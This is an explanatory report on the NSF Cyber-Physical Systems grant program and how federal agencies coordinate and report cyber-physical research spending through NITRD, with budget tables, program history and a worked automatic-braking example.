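# The NSF Cyber-Physical Systems Program and Federal Coordination Through NITRD

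## What NITRD and the NSF Cyber-Physical Systems program are

The Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS) program of the U.S. National Science Foundation (NSF) awards grants for research on machines in which computing controls a physical process, such as cars, aircraft, power grids and insulin pumps. NSF is a federal agency that funds basic research, mostly at universities. The Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) Program is the framework through which federal agencies coordinate their computing research and report the spending to Congress. It awards no grants. NSF takes part in NITRD and reports its cyber-physical grants there.

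### A worked example: automatic braking

A cyber-physical system is an engineered system in which computation and physical processes continuously affect each other. NSF's *Cyber-Physical System Foundations and Connected Communities (CPS)* calls this relationship a "tight, bidirectional interdependence," which often includes the people who use the system.

In a car that brakes by itself, a radar or camera (the sensor) measures the distance to an obstacle and how fast the gap is closing. A processor calculates whether a collision is coming and how hard to brake. A valve or motor in the brake system (the actuator) then presses the pads. The car slows, the gap changes, and a few hundredths of a second later the sensor measures it again. This is a feedback loop because the software's output changes the physical conditions that the sensor measures next. If the car slows less than the processor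 predicted, the next measurement shows the error and the processor can increase the braking pressure.

The loop also has a deadline set by physics. Suppose the car travels at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph), a stationary obstacle stands 40 metres ahead, and the tires can slow the car by 7 metres per second every second. Stopping takes v²/2a = 400/14, or about 28.6 metres. That leaves 11.4 metres, which the car covers in 0.57 seconds, and sensing, computing and building up brake pressure must all fit inside that time. If a correct command takes effect after 0.7 seconds, the car hits the obstacle at about 6 metres per second. On a wet road that allows only 5 metres per second every second, stopping takes the full 40 metres and leaves no time to spare, so nobody could tell from the code alone whether the software is safe.

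NSF gave this mixture as the reason for a separate research program. Computer science builds on discrete mathematics and engineering mostly on continuous mathematics. In its 2008 solicitation, *Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)*, NSF said that without a theory joining the two, engineers could not guarantee safety by design and had to rely on testing, which was becoming unmanageable as systems grew. NSF said certification accounted for more than half of such systems' total cost.

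### NITRD from the top down

In the early 1990s several federal agencies ran high-performance computing programs, but no central body planned across them. Figliola (2015), in *The Federal Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Program*, gives this as the reason Congress passed the High-Performance Computing Act of 1991, which is NITRD's legal basis. Congress has since extended the law well beyond supercomputers. The U.S. Code provisions on NITRD did not mention cyber-physical systems until January 2017, years after NSF began funding research under that name.

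The Act makes the President responsible for NITRD and gives most of the work to the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the White House science office. The director sets goals, defines the subject categories for reporting, arranges coordination and sends Congress an annual report. The Act gives the director little power over funding, only a duty to "encourage and monitor" the agencies' efforts to allocate enough resources. Each agency writes its own budget request and reports the NITRD portion to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which assembles the President's budget.

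| Body | Authority | Research money |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | Writes the law | Appropriates it to each agency separately |
| OMB | Reviews agencies' requests | Shapes the President's request; funds no projects |
| OSTP director | Sets NITRD's goals and reporting categories | None to distribute through NITRD |
| National Science and Technology Council | Coordinates science policy across the executive branch | None |
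| NITRD Subcommittee of the Council | Manages NITRD and its organization | None |
| Interagency working groups | Share plans and coordinate research on one subject | None of their own |
| National Coordination Office | Supplies staff, planning help and meeting space | None |
| Agencies such as NSF | Choose and run their own research | Their own appropriations |

The Council is a cabinet-level body that OSTP manages. According to NITRD, the Committee on Science and Technology Enterprise sits between the Council and the Subcommittee. Senior research managers from the agencies serve on the Subcommittee, while the working groups below it consist largely of program managers, who handle the research portfolios day to day.

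So when the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement to the President's FY* (2026) puts the NITRD request for fiscal year 2026 at $7.8 billion, the figure is a sum of many agencies' requests. Nobody at NITRD can spend it. (This budget supplement, as the annual report is known, lists the Department of Defense, or DoD, under the name Department of War.)

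The law also provides for periodic outside review, which is done by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), whose members come mainly from industry and universities. In its August 2007 review, *Leadership Under Challenge*, PCAST found that the agencies benefited from contact with one another. Officials reviewed one another's grant proposals, attended one another's research meetings and sometimes set up formal joint projects. But PCAST judged the coordination "inadequate to meet anticipated national needs" and asked for a strategic plan and measures of progress.

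PCAST's *Designing a Digital Future* (2010) judged NITRD's working groups successful, but pointed out that each agency's representatives are there to advance their own agency's mission, and that NITRD has the charter and staff to coordinate programs, "not to create them". It also found that the total reported through NITRD overstated federal spending on computing research. Experts examined the 100 largest awards that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had counted toward NITRD, worth nearly $600 million, and classed only 2 to 11 percent of the money as computing research. The rest paid for computing infrastructure that served biomedicine. PCAST picked NIH because its records were open enough to check, and suspected similar problems at other agencies, but the NIH percentage is weak evidence about NSF in particular.

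The OSTP director, whom the Act puts in charge of NITRD, co-chaired PCAST both times. That is a reason to give the criticisms more weight than the praise.

### Four things that are easy to confuse

The CPS program has money and awards it as grants. Researchers send proposals to NSF, reviewers assess them, and NSF funds some.

A program component area is a heading in the budget supplement under which agencies group related projects and report what they spend, not a program that people can apply to for grants. The heading for cyber-physical research has been Computing-Enabled Networked Physical Systems (CNPS) since the FY 2018 budget, which dropped the older High Confidence Software and Systems (HCSS) area.

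An interagency working group is a standing group of officials who share plans on one subject. The group for cyber-physical research is now also called CNPS.

In a joint solicitation, several agencies issue a single call for proposals. NSF's 2024 *Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)* solicitation was one, with the Departments of Homeland Security, Transportation and Agriculture as partners. If Homeland Security or Transportation chose a proposal to fund, it transferred the money to NSF, which made the award. The Department of Agriculture's research institute could make awards itself, under its own limit on overhead costs.

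Suppose a university won $500,000 under that call to study braking on wet roads. NSF would sign the award, perhaps with money from the Department of Transportation's Federal Highway Administration. NSF would later include the sum in its NITRD figures, probably under CNPS, and an NSF program officer might describe the project to colleagues in the working group, but neither the reporting nor the meeting would transfer any money.

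### How the CPS program began

Agency officials developed the idea before it had a budget. In 2004 NITRD's HCSS coordinating group began a series of workshops for academic and industry researchers and federal program managers. The workshops covered medical devices, aviation safety, and the control systems of industrial plants and utilities. They also covered a need common to all of these areas, an operating system that engineers could trust to act on time.

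PCAST's 2007 review then put the subject first among its technical priorities, under the name "NIT systems connected with the physical world" (NIT is networking and information technology). It was one of four areas that PCAST wanted to grow faster than the rest as new funding arrived. PCAST cited competition from a European public-private program for embedded computing, which planned to invest 5.4 billion euros between 2007 and 2013. It also cited the technical demands on these systems, which must work in real time with limited power and memory. Most must also keep working under attack or stress. PCAST asked the NITRD Subcommittee for a multi-agency federal plan, and asked the agencies to strengthen or create interdisciplinary research programs.

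NSF took up the second request in 2008. Citing the PCAST review, it announced a competition of about $30 million for 30 to 40 awards, with proposals due in February 2009. Its computing and engineering directorates ran the program together.

PCAST renewed the case in its 2010 review, recommending that NSF and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) work with agencies whose problems involve the physical world to increase research on sensors, robotics and the integration of computing into physical systems. NSF's *Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)* solicitation for fiscal year 2013 cites that review.

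Although NSF already had a program, NITRD's interagency group on cyber-physical systems argued for a multi-agency effort in *Winning the Future with Science and Technology for 21st Century Smart Systems* (2011). The group argued that medical devices, cars and aircraft kept facing the same engineering problems, and that solving them was too large a job for any one agency or industry. It quoted U.S. carmakers as finding their worst difficulties in the interactions between modules from different suppliers, rather than in the software of any single module. The paper was a bid for a major new investment, and its evidence that the problems recur across industries is better than its evidence that a multi-agency initiative would solve them.

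*Cyber-Physical System Foundations and Connected Communities (NSF CPS) Program*, a set of slides by NSF program officers Dubey, Sokolsky and Wachter, lists 1,424 CPS awards from 2009 to 2025, totaling about $855.98 million. That is roughly $600,000 an award and $50 million a year. The yearly figure is well above the $30 million or so that NSF advertised for the competitions of 2009, 2013 and 2024. The slides do not explain the gap, but early-career proposals, which the program also took from 2013, may account for some of it. There were probably fewer projects than awards, because universities working together can each submit a proposal and receive an award for their own share.

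### The 2025 merger

On 25 July 2025, NSF folded the CPS program into a much larger solicitation, NSF 25-543, Future Computing Research (Future CoRe). NSF's *Computer and Information Science and Engineering* (2025) covers eleven programs. One of them, Cyber-Physical System Foundations and Connected Communities, still abbreviated CPS, combines the old CPS program with Smart and Connected Communities, which had spent about $301.8 million on 560 awards for technology to address the needs of particular communities. According to the program officers' slides, the merger reflects the maturing of the field.

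Applicants now choose between two tracks. The foundational track (CPS-FR) is for theories, methods and tools that work across many kinds of system, including safe machine learning and methods for verifying systems that contain AI. A better braking controller for one model of car would not qualify unless the method also worked on other machines. The community-inspired track (CPS-CIR) starts from the needs of a defined community, geographic or otherwise, whose members must help shape the research questions. NSF held a public briefing on the two tracks on 28 August 2025 (Gigax, 2025).

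The size of the grants changed more than the subject matter.

| Solicitation | Project classes | Expected funding |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Small: up to $200,000 a year for 3 years. Medium: up to $500,000 a year for 3 years. Large: up to $1 million a year for 5 years | About $30 million, 30–40 awards |
| FY 2013 | Breakthrough: up to $500,000. Synergy: up to $1 million. Frontiers: up to $7 million | About $32 million, 20–32 awards |
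| 2024 | Small: up to $600,000. Medium: up to $1.2 million. Frontier: up to $7 million | About $30 million, 20–31 awards |
| 2025 (Future CoRe) | One class: up to $1 million for up to 4 years | $280 million a year across eleven programs, 400–600 awards |

The new terms are better for small teams. The ceiling for a Small project in 2024 was $600,000, the same in nominal dollars as in 2008. The same team may now request $1 million and take an extra year, although NSF discourages budgets above $300,000 in any single year. The new terms are worse for large projects, because Future CoRe has no equivalent of the Frontier grants, which NSF had reserved for problems that a set of smaller projects could not solve. NSF expected to make only one Frontier award in 2024, but a grant at the full $7 million would have used almost a quarter of that year's funding. The change also runs counter to PCAST's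 main complaint in 2007, that the government was funding too many small, short projects and too few large ones.

NSF no longer publishes a separate expected amount for cyber-physical research, only the $280 million total for all eleven programs. It also dropped the special requirements of the old solicitations. The 2024 solicitation required every CPS proposal to include a plan for experiments and evaluation, and the 2013 solicitation required any project longer than three years to experiment on an actual cyber-physical system. NSF now "strongly" encourages prototypes and tests in the foundational track, and its program officers warn applicants that reviewers look for convincing evaluation.

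NSF issued another large batch of funding notices on 17 August 2026, twelve in all and worth more than $1.5 billion. The University of Kentucky told its researchers that several revise core programs to fit the agency's reorganization, and Jamison (2026) reported in *NSF Unveils $1.5B in Science & Engineering Funding* that applicants may request up to five years of support. None of the twelve replaces Future CoRe. The only computing-directorate entry in NSF's *August 2026 Notices of Funding Opportunity for Foundational Research* (2026) is Expeditions in Computing, a program for ambitious research agendas across the field. The archived copy of NSF's 2021 *Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)* solicitation still lists NSF 25-543 as the latest version. The batch also includes new notices from two engineering divisions that helped run the old CPS competitions, one covering electrical and communications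 systems and the other covering civil, mechanical and manufacturing research. Some cyber-physical projects may get funding through those notices instead.

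## How cyber-physical research is classified and counted

Agencies assign each dollar they report to NITRD to a single budget category, called a program component area. The apparent size of federal cyber-physical research therefore depends partly on how officials define these categories, and they have changed the definitions several times.

### What "high confidence" meant

High Confidence Software and Systems (HCSS), the predecessor of CNPS, began as a category for dependable computing in general. The HCSS Coordinating Group's *High Confidence Software and Systems Research Needs* (2001) defines a high confidence system as one that "behaves in a well-understood and predictable fashion." Such a system must also withstand attacks and natural hazards and not contribute to accidents or unacceptable losses. Under this definition, a brake controller that had worked for ten years would still fall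 short if nobody could predict what it would do on ice with a broken sensor.

Vehicles were one of many applications, alongside health care, power generation, financial services and law enforcement. The group proposed software control of physical systems as an area for engineering experiments, and gave the example of coordinating a car's fuel delivery, steering and braking. It wrote that engineers could systematically design the rules for controlling a machine in one mode of operation, but that the software that switched the machine between modes had no comparable engineering basis.

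A few years later, many of the projects that agencies counted under HCSS were about computer security. NSF's examples in the *Supplement to the President's FY 2005 Budget* include encryption, computer forensics and defenses against denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a network with traffic, as well as controllers embedded in machines. The National Security Agency (NSA) contributed a programming language for cryptography. These projects shared the problem of certification. Showing that a complex system was safe and secure, when it was possible at all, took so much money and time that it discouraged new technology.

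By FY 2009, cyber-physical systems had become the leading research theme in NITRD's HCSS category. *High Confidence Software and Systems (HCSS)*, the category's chapter in that year's budget supplement, puts new scientific foundations for these systems first among its research priorities. NSF's entry mentions only "joint exploratory research" toward them by its computing and engineering directorates, which fits a program that had not yet made its first awards. The chapter also covers test methods for voting machines, a national database of software vulnerabilities and the secure implementation of cryptography, so HCSS funding was not limited to cyber-physical research.

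### Did NITRD retire HCSS or rename it?

The change from HCSS to CNPS was part of a wider revision of NITRD's categories. In August 2015, PCAST recommended updating them to reflect current technology and national priorities. The number of categories then rose from eight to ten, according to NSF's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD)*, a chapter of the agency's FY 2017 budget request. In January 2016, the NITRD Subcommittee set up a committee to review the categories again, and the committee's changes took effect in the FY 2018 budget.

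Official accounts differ on whether HCSS was retired or renamed. NSF's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD)* chapter for FY 2018 lists HCSS as retired and CNPS as new. NITRD wrote on its web page for the FY 2018 categories that HCSS "was renamed." NITRD's FY 2018 budget supplement, *The Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Program* (2017), marks CNPS as new in its list of categories, but its budget chart plots HCSS and CNPS as one line, with a note that their scope and agency reporting were "essentially unchanged."

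The evidence suggests that HCSS was renamed CNPS. The supplement's full description of CNPS repeats the final definition of HCSS that NITRD had published for FY 2017, with only the name changed. NSF estimated its FY 2016 funding for HCSS at $85.82 million and later reported $85.93 million for the same year under CNPS. The two figures are this close partly by luck, since the first is an estimate and the second is actual funding. But NSF's FY 2016 figure for large-scale data research changed far more, from $110.42 million to $248.87 million, when that category's boundaries expanded to include work from a discontinued one.

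CNPS also kept some parts of HCSS that have little to do with machines. In both years, NSF included money for access to digital biological and paleontological data. CNPS also covers advanced manufacturing and research on connected communities, so its total is not the CPS program's budget. NSF reported $112.1 million under CNPS for FY 2024, more than twice the CPS program's average of about $50 million a year.

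Other categories came to cover parts of the subject. NITRD moved the robotics work in HCSS to a separate robotics category in FY 2017, a year before the change of name. In FY 2020, it added an artificial intelligence (AI) category and updated its definition of the software category, now called Software Productivity, Sustainability, and Quality. That category covers methods for producing software with few defects or vulnerabilities, whether or not the software controls a machine.

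The AI category seems to have taken little from CNPS at NSF. The agency's CNPS funding was $76.88 million in FY 2017, according to NSF's *Summary Tables* for the FY 2019 request, and $75.0 million in FY 2018, according to NITRD's *The Networking & Information Technology Research & Development Program* (2019), which applied the new AI category to that year as well.

### Why the totals do not form a long series

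Agencies estimated HCSS funding at between $144 million and $153 million for FY 2004 and requested an amount in the same range for FY 2005. The CNPS total for FY 2016 was $147.7 million. Treating these figures as a single series would make funding appear flat for a decade, before adjusting for inflation.

The older and newer figures measure different things, though. The older figures include network security and cryptography, while by FY 2017 cybersecurity had its own heading. They also predate the removal of robotics. The agencies changed too. NSA and DARPA, the Defense Department's agency for high-risk research, were HCSS agencies in the FY 2005 supplement, but by the FY 2018 supplement NSA reported no NITRD funding and DARPA reported none under CNPS.

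The totals after the name change are also inconsistent. NSF proposed to increase its CNPS funding by $5.4 million between FY 2017 and FY 2019. The computing directorate's share would fall by $3.6 million, while the engineering directorate, which had reported nothing under CNPS in FY 2017, would add $9 million. Engineering already helped run the CPS program, so the $9 million probably reflected a change in where it reported the money rather than a new interest in the subject.

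The Department of Energy (DOE) has a larger effect on the CNPS total. It reported nothing under CNPS from FY 2016 through its FY 2020 request, then $41.7 million for FY 2024. But the FY 2009 supplement lists its electricity office as working on the security of power-grid control systems, as a participant in HCSS rather than one of its main agencies. At least some of the $41.7 million may therefore be for existing work that DOE had not previously reported under CNPS. The CNPS total rose by 45 percent between FY 2018 and FY 2024, from $148.5 million to $215.9 million, but by 17 percent if DOE is excluded.

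Comparing FY 2017 with FY 2018 is safer than one might expect from the two official names, but a twenty-year comparison is almost meaningless.

### The figures for FY 2024 to FY 2026

The latest figures come from NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement*, published in May 2026. The percentages below are calculated from them.

| Agency, CNPS only ($ millions) | FY 2024 actual | FY 2025 estimate | FY 2026 request | Proposed change from FY 2025 |
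|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| NSF | 112.1 | 129.9 | 37.0 | −72% |
| Department of Energy | 41.7 | 64.8 | 9.9 | −85% |
| DoD, excluding DARPA | 25.8 | 23.2 | 15.3 | −34% |
| National Institutes of Health | 15.5 | 15.4 | 9.3 | −40% |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | 8.7 | 8.0 | 5.1 | −36% |
| NASA | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 0% |
| Department of Homeland Security | 3.6 | 3.6 | 7.1 | +97% |
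| Department of Agriculture | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0% |
| Department of Transportation (DOT) | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | +50% |
| **Total** | **215.9** | **252.2** | **91.5** | **−64%** |

The last column of dollar figures shows what the President proposed to Congress in May 2025 for fiscal year (FY) 2026. NITRD published these figures seven months into that fiscal year and warns that they may not reflect final spending after Congress passes full-year appropriations. The FY 2025 estimates are based on the appropriations Congress enacted for that year. Even the "actual" column shows budget authority, the legal permission to commit money, rather than money spent.

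CNPS was already the smallest of the twelve categories, and its proposed cut was the deepest. Funding for NITRD as a whole would have fallen by 33 percent. NSF and DOE together accounted for 92 percent of the proposed drop in CNPS.

NITRD gives two reasons for the reductions in every category except electronics, the only one that would have grown. One is that actual funding in high-priority areas tends to exceed requests, because agencies receive and fund more proposals that fit their priorities. The other is that agencies are seeking savings and aligning their spending with the administration's priorities.

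The first reason has some support, but it explains little of a cut this large. For FY 2018, the agencies requested $128.0 million for CNPS and later reported $148.5 million, or 16 percent more. Almost all of the increase came from DoD, while NSF ended up with slightly less than it requested. For FY 2026, actual funding would have to be 176 percent above the request to match the FY 2025 estimate.

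NSF proposed to cut its AI category by 25 percent and each of the other eleven by between 55 and 81 percent. Its 72 percent cut to CNPS is well within that range, so there is no sign that the administration singled out cyber-physical research at NSF. CNPS was vulnerable to NSF cuts because it depends so heavily on the agency. NSF supplied 52 percent of the CNPS total in both FY 2024 and FY 2025, compared with 17 percent of all NITRD funding in FY 2025. Under the request, NSF's share of CNPS would have dropped to 40 percent, though it would have remained the largest funder.

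### One grant, four possible headings

Suppose NSF awards $1 million to a team that trains a neural network to steer and brake a car, then proves mathematically that the car will keep a safe distance under stated conditions. The grant would add $1 million to the NITRD total however it is classified, but its effect on the category totals is harder to predict.

Cyber-physical research fits most naturally in CNPS, because NITRD lists "assured autonomy" and AI for cyber-physical systems among that category's main concerns. But three other categories cover related work. The AI category includes research on making AI systems dependable and controllable, the robotics category includes the physical safety of autonomous systems in automated transportation, and the software category includes assurance and reliability.

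Agencies choose the category, and NSF explains its choices mostly in terms of whole programs, so a project's classification could depend more on the program the team applied to than on the research it did. NSF lists the CPS program under CNPS and its National Robotics Initiative under robotics. The funding directorate could matter too. In its FY 2017 request, NSF said that the engineering directorate's contribution to the software category came mainly from cyber-physical systems and robotics, so a CPS grant could have been counted under software if engineering funded it. The software category is also poorly documented. NITRD's 2026 list of agencies that report under it omits NSF, although the budget tables show $66.1 million for NSF in that category for FY 2025.

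The supplement has a separate table meant to deal with part of this problem. Agencies estimate how much of their funding in each non-AI category also supports AI research, and NITRD adds those amounts to the AI category to get a government-wide AI total. The money also stays in its original category, so adding the two tables to get total NITRD funding would count it twice.

NSF appears to have calculated its entries in that table as round percentages rather than by counting projects. For CNPS, it reported $22.4 million of AI research in FY 2024, $26.0 million in FY 2025 and $7.4 million in the FY 2026 request, each 20.0 percent of its CNPS figure for that year. The Department of Homeland Security's entries stay at about a quarter and the National Institutes of Health's at about a third. Applying NSF's FY 2025 percentages to the $1 million grant would give the following result.

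| Heading NSF chooses | AI share of that heading at NSF, FY 2025 | Amount added to the federal AI total |
|---|---:|---:|
| CNPS | 20% | $200,000 |
| Software quality | 20% | $200,000 |
| Robotics | 40% | $400,000 |
| Artificial intelligence | 100% | $1,000,000 |

So the same research could count five times as much toward federal AI funding under one heading as under another. If NSF chose the AI heading, the grant would also be missing from the CNPS total, where a reader might look for cyber-physical research.

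The percentages also change over time. In the FY 2020 request, NSF classed $38.9 million of its $70.6 million for CNPS as AI research, or 55 percent. The share has since fallen, but cyber-physical researchers are unlikely to have lost interest in AI. NSF may have moved some projects to the AI category or changed how it estimates the share.

Across all agencies, the AI portion of CNPS appears to have nearly doubled, from $32.5 million in FY 2024 to $62.9 million in FY 2025. A single $30.0 million entry from DOE accounts for almost all of the increase, and DOE reported no AI funding under CNPS in FY 2024 or in the FY 2026 request.

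Some work on automated vehicles may not appear under an obvious heading. DOT estimated $7.0 million for robotics and autonomous systems in FY 2019. NITRD now says that the department still has activities in that area but does not report funding under that heading. The $1.0 million that DOT reported under CNPS for FY 2025 is therefore a poor measure of its spending on automated-vehicle research.

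## How the agencies coordinate: the working group, joint grants and standards

All nine departments and agencies that report spending under CNPS also belong to an interagency working group of the same name. However, agencies have jointly funded cyber-physical projects mostly by joining NSF's calls for proposals.

### Where the working group came from

In February 2013, NITRD had two groups for cyber-physical systems research. According to NITRD's website at the time, the HCSS Coordinating Group covered the engineering, verification and certification of dependable systems, including cyber-physical ones. The CPS Senior Steering Group, which was more directly involved in budget decisions, coordinated "programs, budgets, and policy recommendations" for cyber-physical research, and its duties included joint planning.

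Officials and researchers met at events such as those on the HCSS group's calendar for that year. These included a workshop in Baltimore on time-critical computing, a meeting at NSF on medical devices, and a NASA symposium on formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a system meets its specification. The 13th annual HCSS Conference was held in Annapolis, so the conference probably dates from about 2001. It kept the HCSS name after that name was no longer used for the budget category.

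The present working group is probably the earlier steering group under a new name, because it still uses the steering group's vision statement for the field (NITRD, 2012) as its guide. NITRD dates the working group to 2013, which is probably off by a year or more. Coordination began before then, since an interagency group argued for a joint research effort in 2011 and the vision statement was published in 2012. The change from steering group to working group seems to have happened after 2013. NITRD's *FY17 Supplement IWG-to-PCA Mapping*, a one-page list of which groups report under which budget category, still includes the steering group, while NITRD's *FY18 Supplement IWG-to-PCA Mapping* lists a group called "CPS (Smart Cities)" in its place.

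The HCSS group continued after the HCSS category ended. The FY 2018 list places it under CNPS, next to the CPS group. By November 2024, when NITRD's *FY2025 IWG Priorities and Associated Programs/Activities* (2024) came out, the CNPS working group was the only one under that heading, and its scope included the safety-critical and security-critical computing that had been the HCSS group's main concern.

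### Who belongs and what they do

William Bradley Martin of NSA chairs the group. NITRD's website puts the number of participating agencies at 23, while the 2024 document lists 18, counting two parts of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) separately.

Some members are regulators. The FDA reviews medical devices, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for vehicles, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration covers workplaces. Their presence matters more than one would expect from their research budgets, because a university team's proof that a braking controller is safe under stated conditions will have little effect on the road unless carmakers and regulators accept that kind of evidence.

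Membership also differs from the spending categories. The FDA belongs to the group but reports no money under CNPS, and neither does DARPA.

The group's three priorities are core science and engineering, including standards and methods of assurance; new ideas, such as applying AI and formal methods to cyber-physical systems; and education.

Under these priorities, the 2024 document lists 35 programs and activities. Only four involve more than one department or independent agency, and NSF is part of all four:

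- the CPS program
- Smart and Connected Communities
- the Civic Innovation Challenge, which supports research for particular communities
- a program on computing for health

The other 31 each belong to a single department or agency, and some have little to do with cyber-physical systems. NIH's entries include a study of chronic pain in lupus and a neural network for estimating fetal weight, both under the education priority. The agencies appear to have filled in the list separately, and it is weak evidence of joint planning. The list also leaves out what officials learn from one another in meetings, the benefit PCAST found in 2007.

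According to NITRD, working groups also organize workshops and speaker series, and compile inventories of projects and test facilities. The CNPS group's web page lists a 2018 guide for agencies that support smart-city technology and a directory of federal smart-city programs, last updated in November 2019. Its newest publication is a May 2022 report on formal methods workshops held in 2019. The page still lists equitable resilience and robustness to climate change as aims. The CNPS section of NITRD's *Supplement to the President's FY 2026 Budget Request* (2026) includes neither, so the page probably predates the change of administration in January 2025.

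### The national plan for resilience research

The group's last documented work was on a national plan for research on cyber-physical resilience. PCAST recommended the plan in February 2024, and that August the NITRD Subcommittee set up a temporary committee to write it. NITRD's *Charge to the Fast-Track Action Committee on Cyber-Physical Systems Resilience* (2024) defines resilience as a system's capacity to keep running, perhaps below peak performance, after it loses some of its functions. In the charge's example, a resilient water treatment plant whose sensors or computer controls fail would keep running with backup systems, auxiliary sensors or manual controls.

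The charge named NSF, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Homeland Security and the White House science office among the co-chairs. The committee had until late June 2025 to send a final draft to the White House science office. NITRD lists the CNPS, cybersecurity and AI working groups as the committee's main support.

In September 2024, the committee asked the public for comments. NITRD's *Federal Register Notice* (2024) gave people one month to respond and set a limit of ten pages. The committee mainly wanted to know how systems could recover and adapt, including after unpredicted threats, and it ruled out responses that dealt only with identifying threats or hardening systems against them. One of the contacts was David Corman, who had been the first-listed NSF program officer on the 2016 and 2017 CPS solicitations. Much of the coordination probably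 happens through people like him, who work on both the grants and the interagency plans.

NITRD posted 20 responses, few for a plan meant to cover energy, water, transportation, medicine, agriculture and space. The respondents include the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, the nonprofit research organization MITRE and the Computing Community Consortium, which represents computing researchers. No utility, carmaker or device manufacturer is named, but two responses are anonymous.

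NITRD scheduled the plan for release in 2025, but it does not appear to have been published. In July 2026, NITRD's page on the subject still listed the *Request for Information on a National Plan for Cyber-Physical Systems Resilience* (2024) first, and the CNPS section of the May 2026 budget supplement does not mention the plan. The committee may have finished a draft that the White House never published. The new administration took office between the request for comments and the deadline, which may help explain why no plan has appeared.

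### How a joint grant works

Marzullo, who directed NSF's division for computer and network systems, announced the first joint CPS solicitation in *NSF Expands Cyber-Physical Systems Program to Include DHS, DOT* (2014). NSF's partners were Homeland Security's science directorate and the Department of Transportation's Federal Highway Administration. The solicitation also introduced an option for turning research results into something an organization could use, which would appeal to agencies with practical missions.

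By 2016 there were five partners, and NSF's solicitation for that year sets out the procedure. NSF drafted and released the call, which had a section for each partner's interests:

- **Homeland Security** wanted defenses against attacks on cyber-physical systems, and verification methods that would shorten design cycles without reducing confidence in safety.
- **The Federal Highway Administration** wanted technology that could work with existing equipment and stay in use for 30 years or more. It noted that the average private vehicle was over ten years old. A braking system that worked only if every nearby car had a new radio would have been a poor fit.
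- **NASA** wanted "Assured Autonomy for Aviation Transformation", including the safe use of drones in shared airspace and research on what it means to trust a system.
- **NIH** gave examples such as artificial organs, which have to sense and respond continuously, and systems to reduce errors in intensive care.
- **The National Institute of Food and Agriculture (NIFA)**, part of the Department of Agriculture, strongly preferred work on connected communities or on real-time data and control for farming.

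Researchers could also propose fundamental work that matched none of these interests. They sent one proposal to NSF and could not have a substantially similar one under consideration at a partner agency. This rule helped keep the agencies from paying for the same project twice.

NSF then ran one review for all the proposals. It assembled panels of outside experts, and staff from the partner agencies worked with NSF staff on the panels relevant to them. NIH needed separate scores, on its own scale of 1 to 9, that left out "broader impacts", the NSF criterion that covers a project's benefits to society. An NSF program officer considered the reviewers' advice and made a recommendation. If a proposal was good enough, the agencies decided which of them would fund it, and the applicants had no say.

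What happened next depended on who was paying.

| Agency funding the project in 2016 | Who made the award | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| NSF | NSF | NSF's usual rules |
| Homeland Security | NSF, with money transferred from Homeland Security | NSF's usual rules |
| Transportation | NSF, with money transferred from Transportation | NSF's usual rules |
| NASA | NASA | NASA's own procurement process |
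| NIH | NIH | Resubmission in NIH format with the same science and no increase in budget, then a second review by an advisory council |
| NIFA | NIFA | Overhead limited to 30 percent of the award |

Every project had to send someone to the program's annual meeting of researchers, whichever agency funded it. Publications had to credit both the joint program and the funding agency.

In the 2014 competition, NSF made CPS awards to researchers at four universities to study whether a small number of automated cars could smooth highway traffic. The Department of Transportation may have provided some of the money. Stern, Cui, Delle Monache and colleagues reported the main experiment in *Dissipation of Stop-and-Go Waves via Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2018). They put more than 20 cars on a circular track, where waves of braking formed without any obstacle, and then damped the waves by controlling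 the speed of a single car. A one-lane ring is much simpler than a highway, where drivers change lanes and enter from ramps.

### Why the list of partners grew and shrank

NASA and NIH probably joined in 2015, since the 2016 solicitation names only NIFA as a new partner. NSF listed the same five partners in 2017. By 2024, only Homeland Security, Transportation and Agriculture remained. NITRD's November 2024 document still lists NIH as a participant in the CPS program, perhaps because NIH was still paying for older projects or because nobody had updated the entry.

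In August 2025, after the CPS program had merged into Future CoRe, Dubey and colleagues presented slides that named only NIFA and the Federal Highway Administration as existing collaborators from other agencies. Homeland Security, a partner a year earlier, was not listed. The program officers were describing current partnerships to prospective applicants and had good reason to include every partner, so the omission suggests that Homeland Security had left, though it does not prove it.

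None of these documents explains the departures. Paperwork is one possible cause, because NASA and NIH handled their own awards, and NIH in particular required a lot from applicants who had already been through one review. But NIFA stayed even though it also made its own awards.

The partners did not visibly enlarge the program. NSF expected to award about $32 million in fiscal year 2013, before it had any partners. With five partners in both 2016 and 2017, it expected to award $34 million and $31.5 million. Either the partners contributed little or NSF left their contributions out of the advertised totals. These figures make it easier to argue that the partnerships influenced which problems researchers worked on than that they paid for much additional research.

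### Standards from NIST, and the Defense Department's separate role

Neither NIST nor DoD was a named partner in the 2014, 2016, 2017 or 2024 solicitations. Both belong to the working group and have contributed in other ways.

NIST's main contribution was a common way of describing these systems. In 2014 it set up a public working group, open to government, companies and universities, which published the *Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems* in May 2016. The voluntary framework divides engineering work into three "facets": conceptualization (deciding what a system should do), realization (designing, building and operating it), and assurance (establishing confidence that it does what its designers intended).

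The framework also sorts concerns about a system into nine "aspects": functional, business, human, trustworthiness, timing, data, boundaries, composition and lifecycle. Trustworthiness includes safety, security, privacy, reliability and resilience. Engineers are supposed to consider each relevant concern in all three facets.

The car's 0.57-second limit in the earlier braking example is a timing concern, though it also affects safety. During conceptualization, the engineers would write down the limit and the conditions under which it applies, such as speed and road surface. During realization, they would choose a sensor, processor and brake actuator that together were fast enough to meet it.

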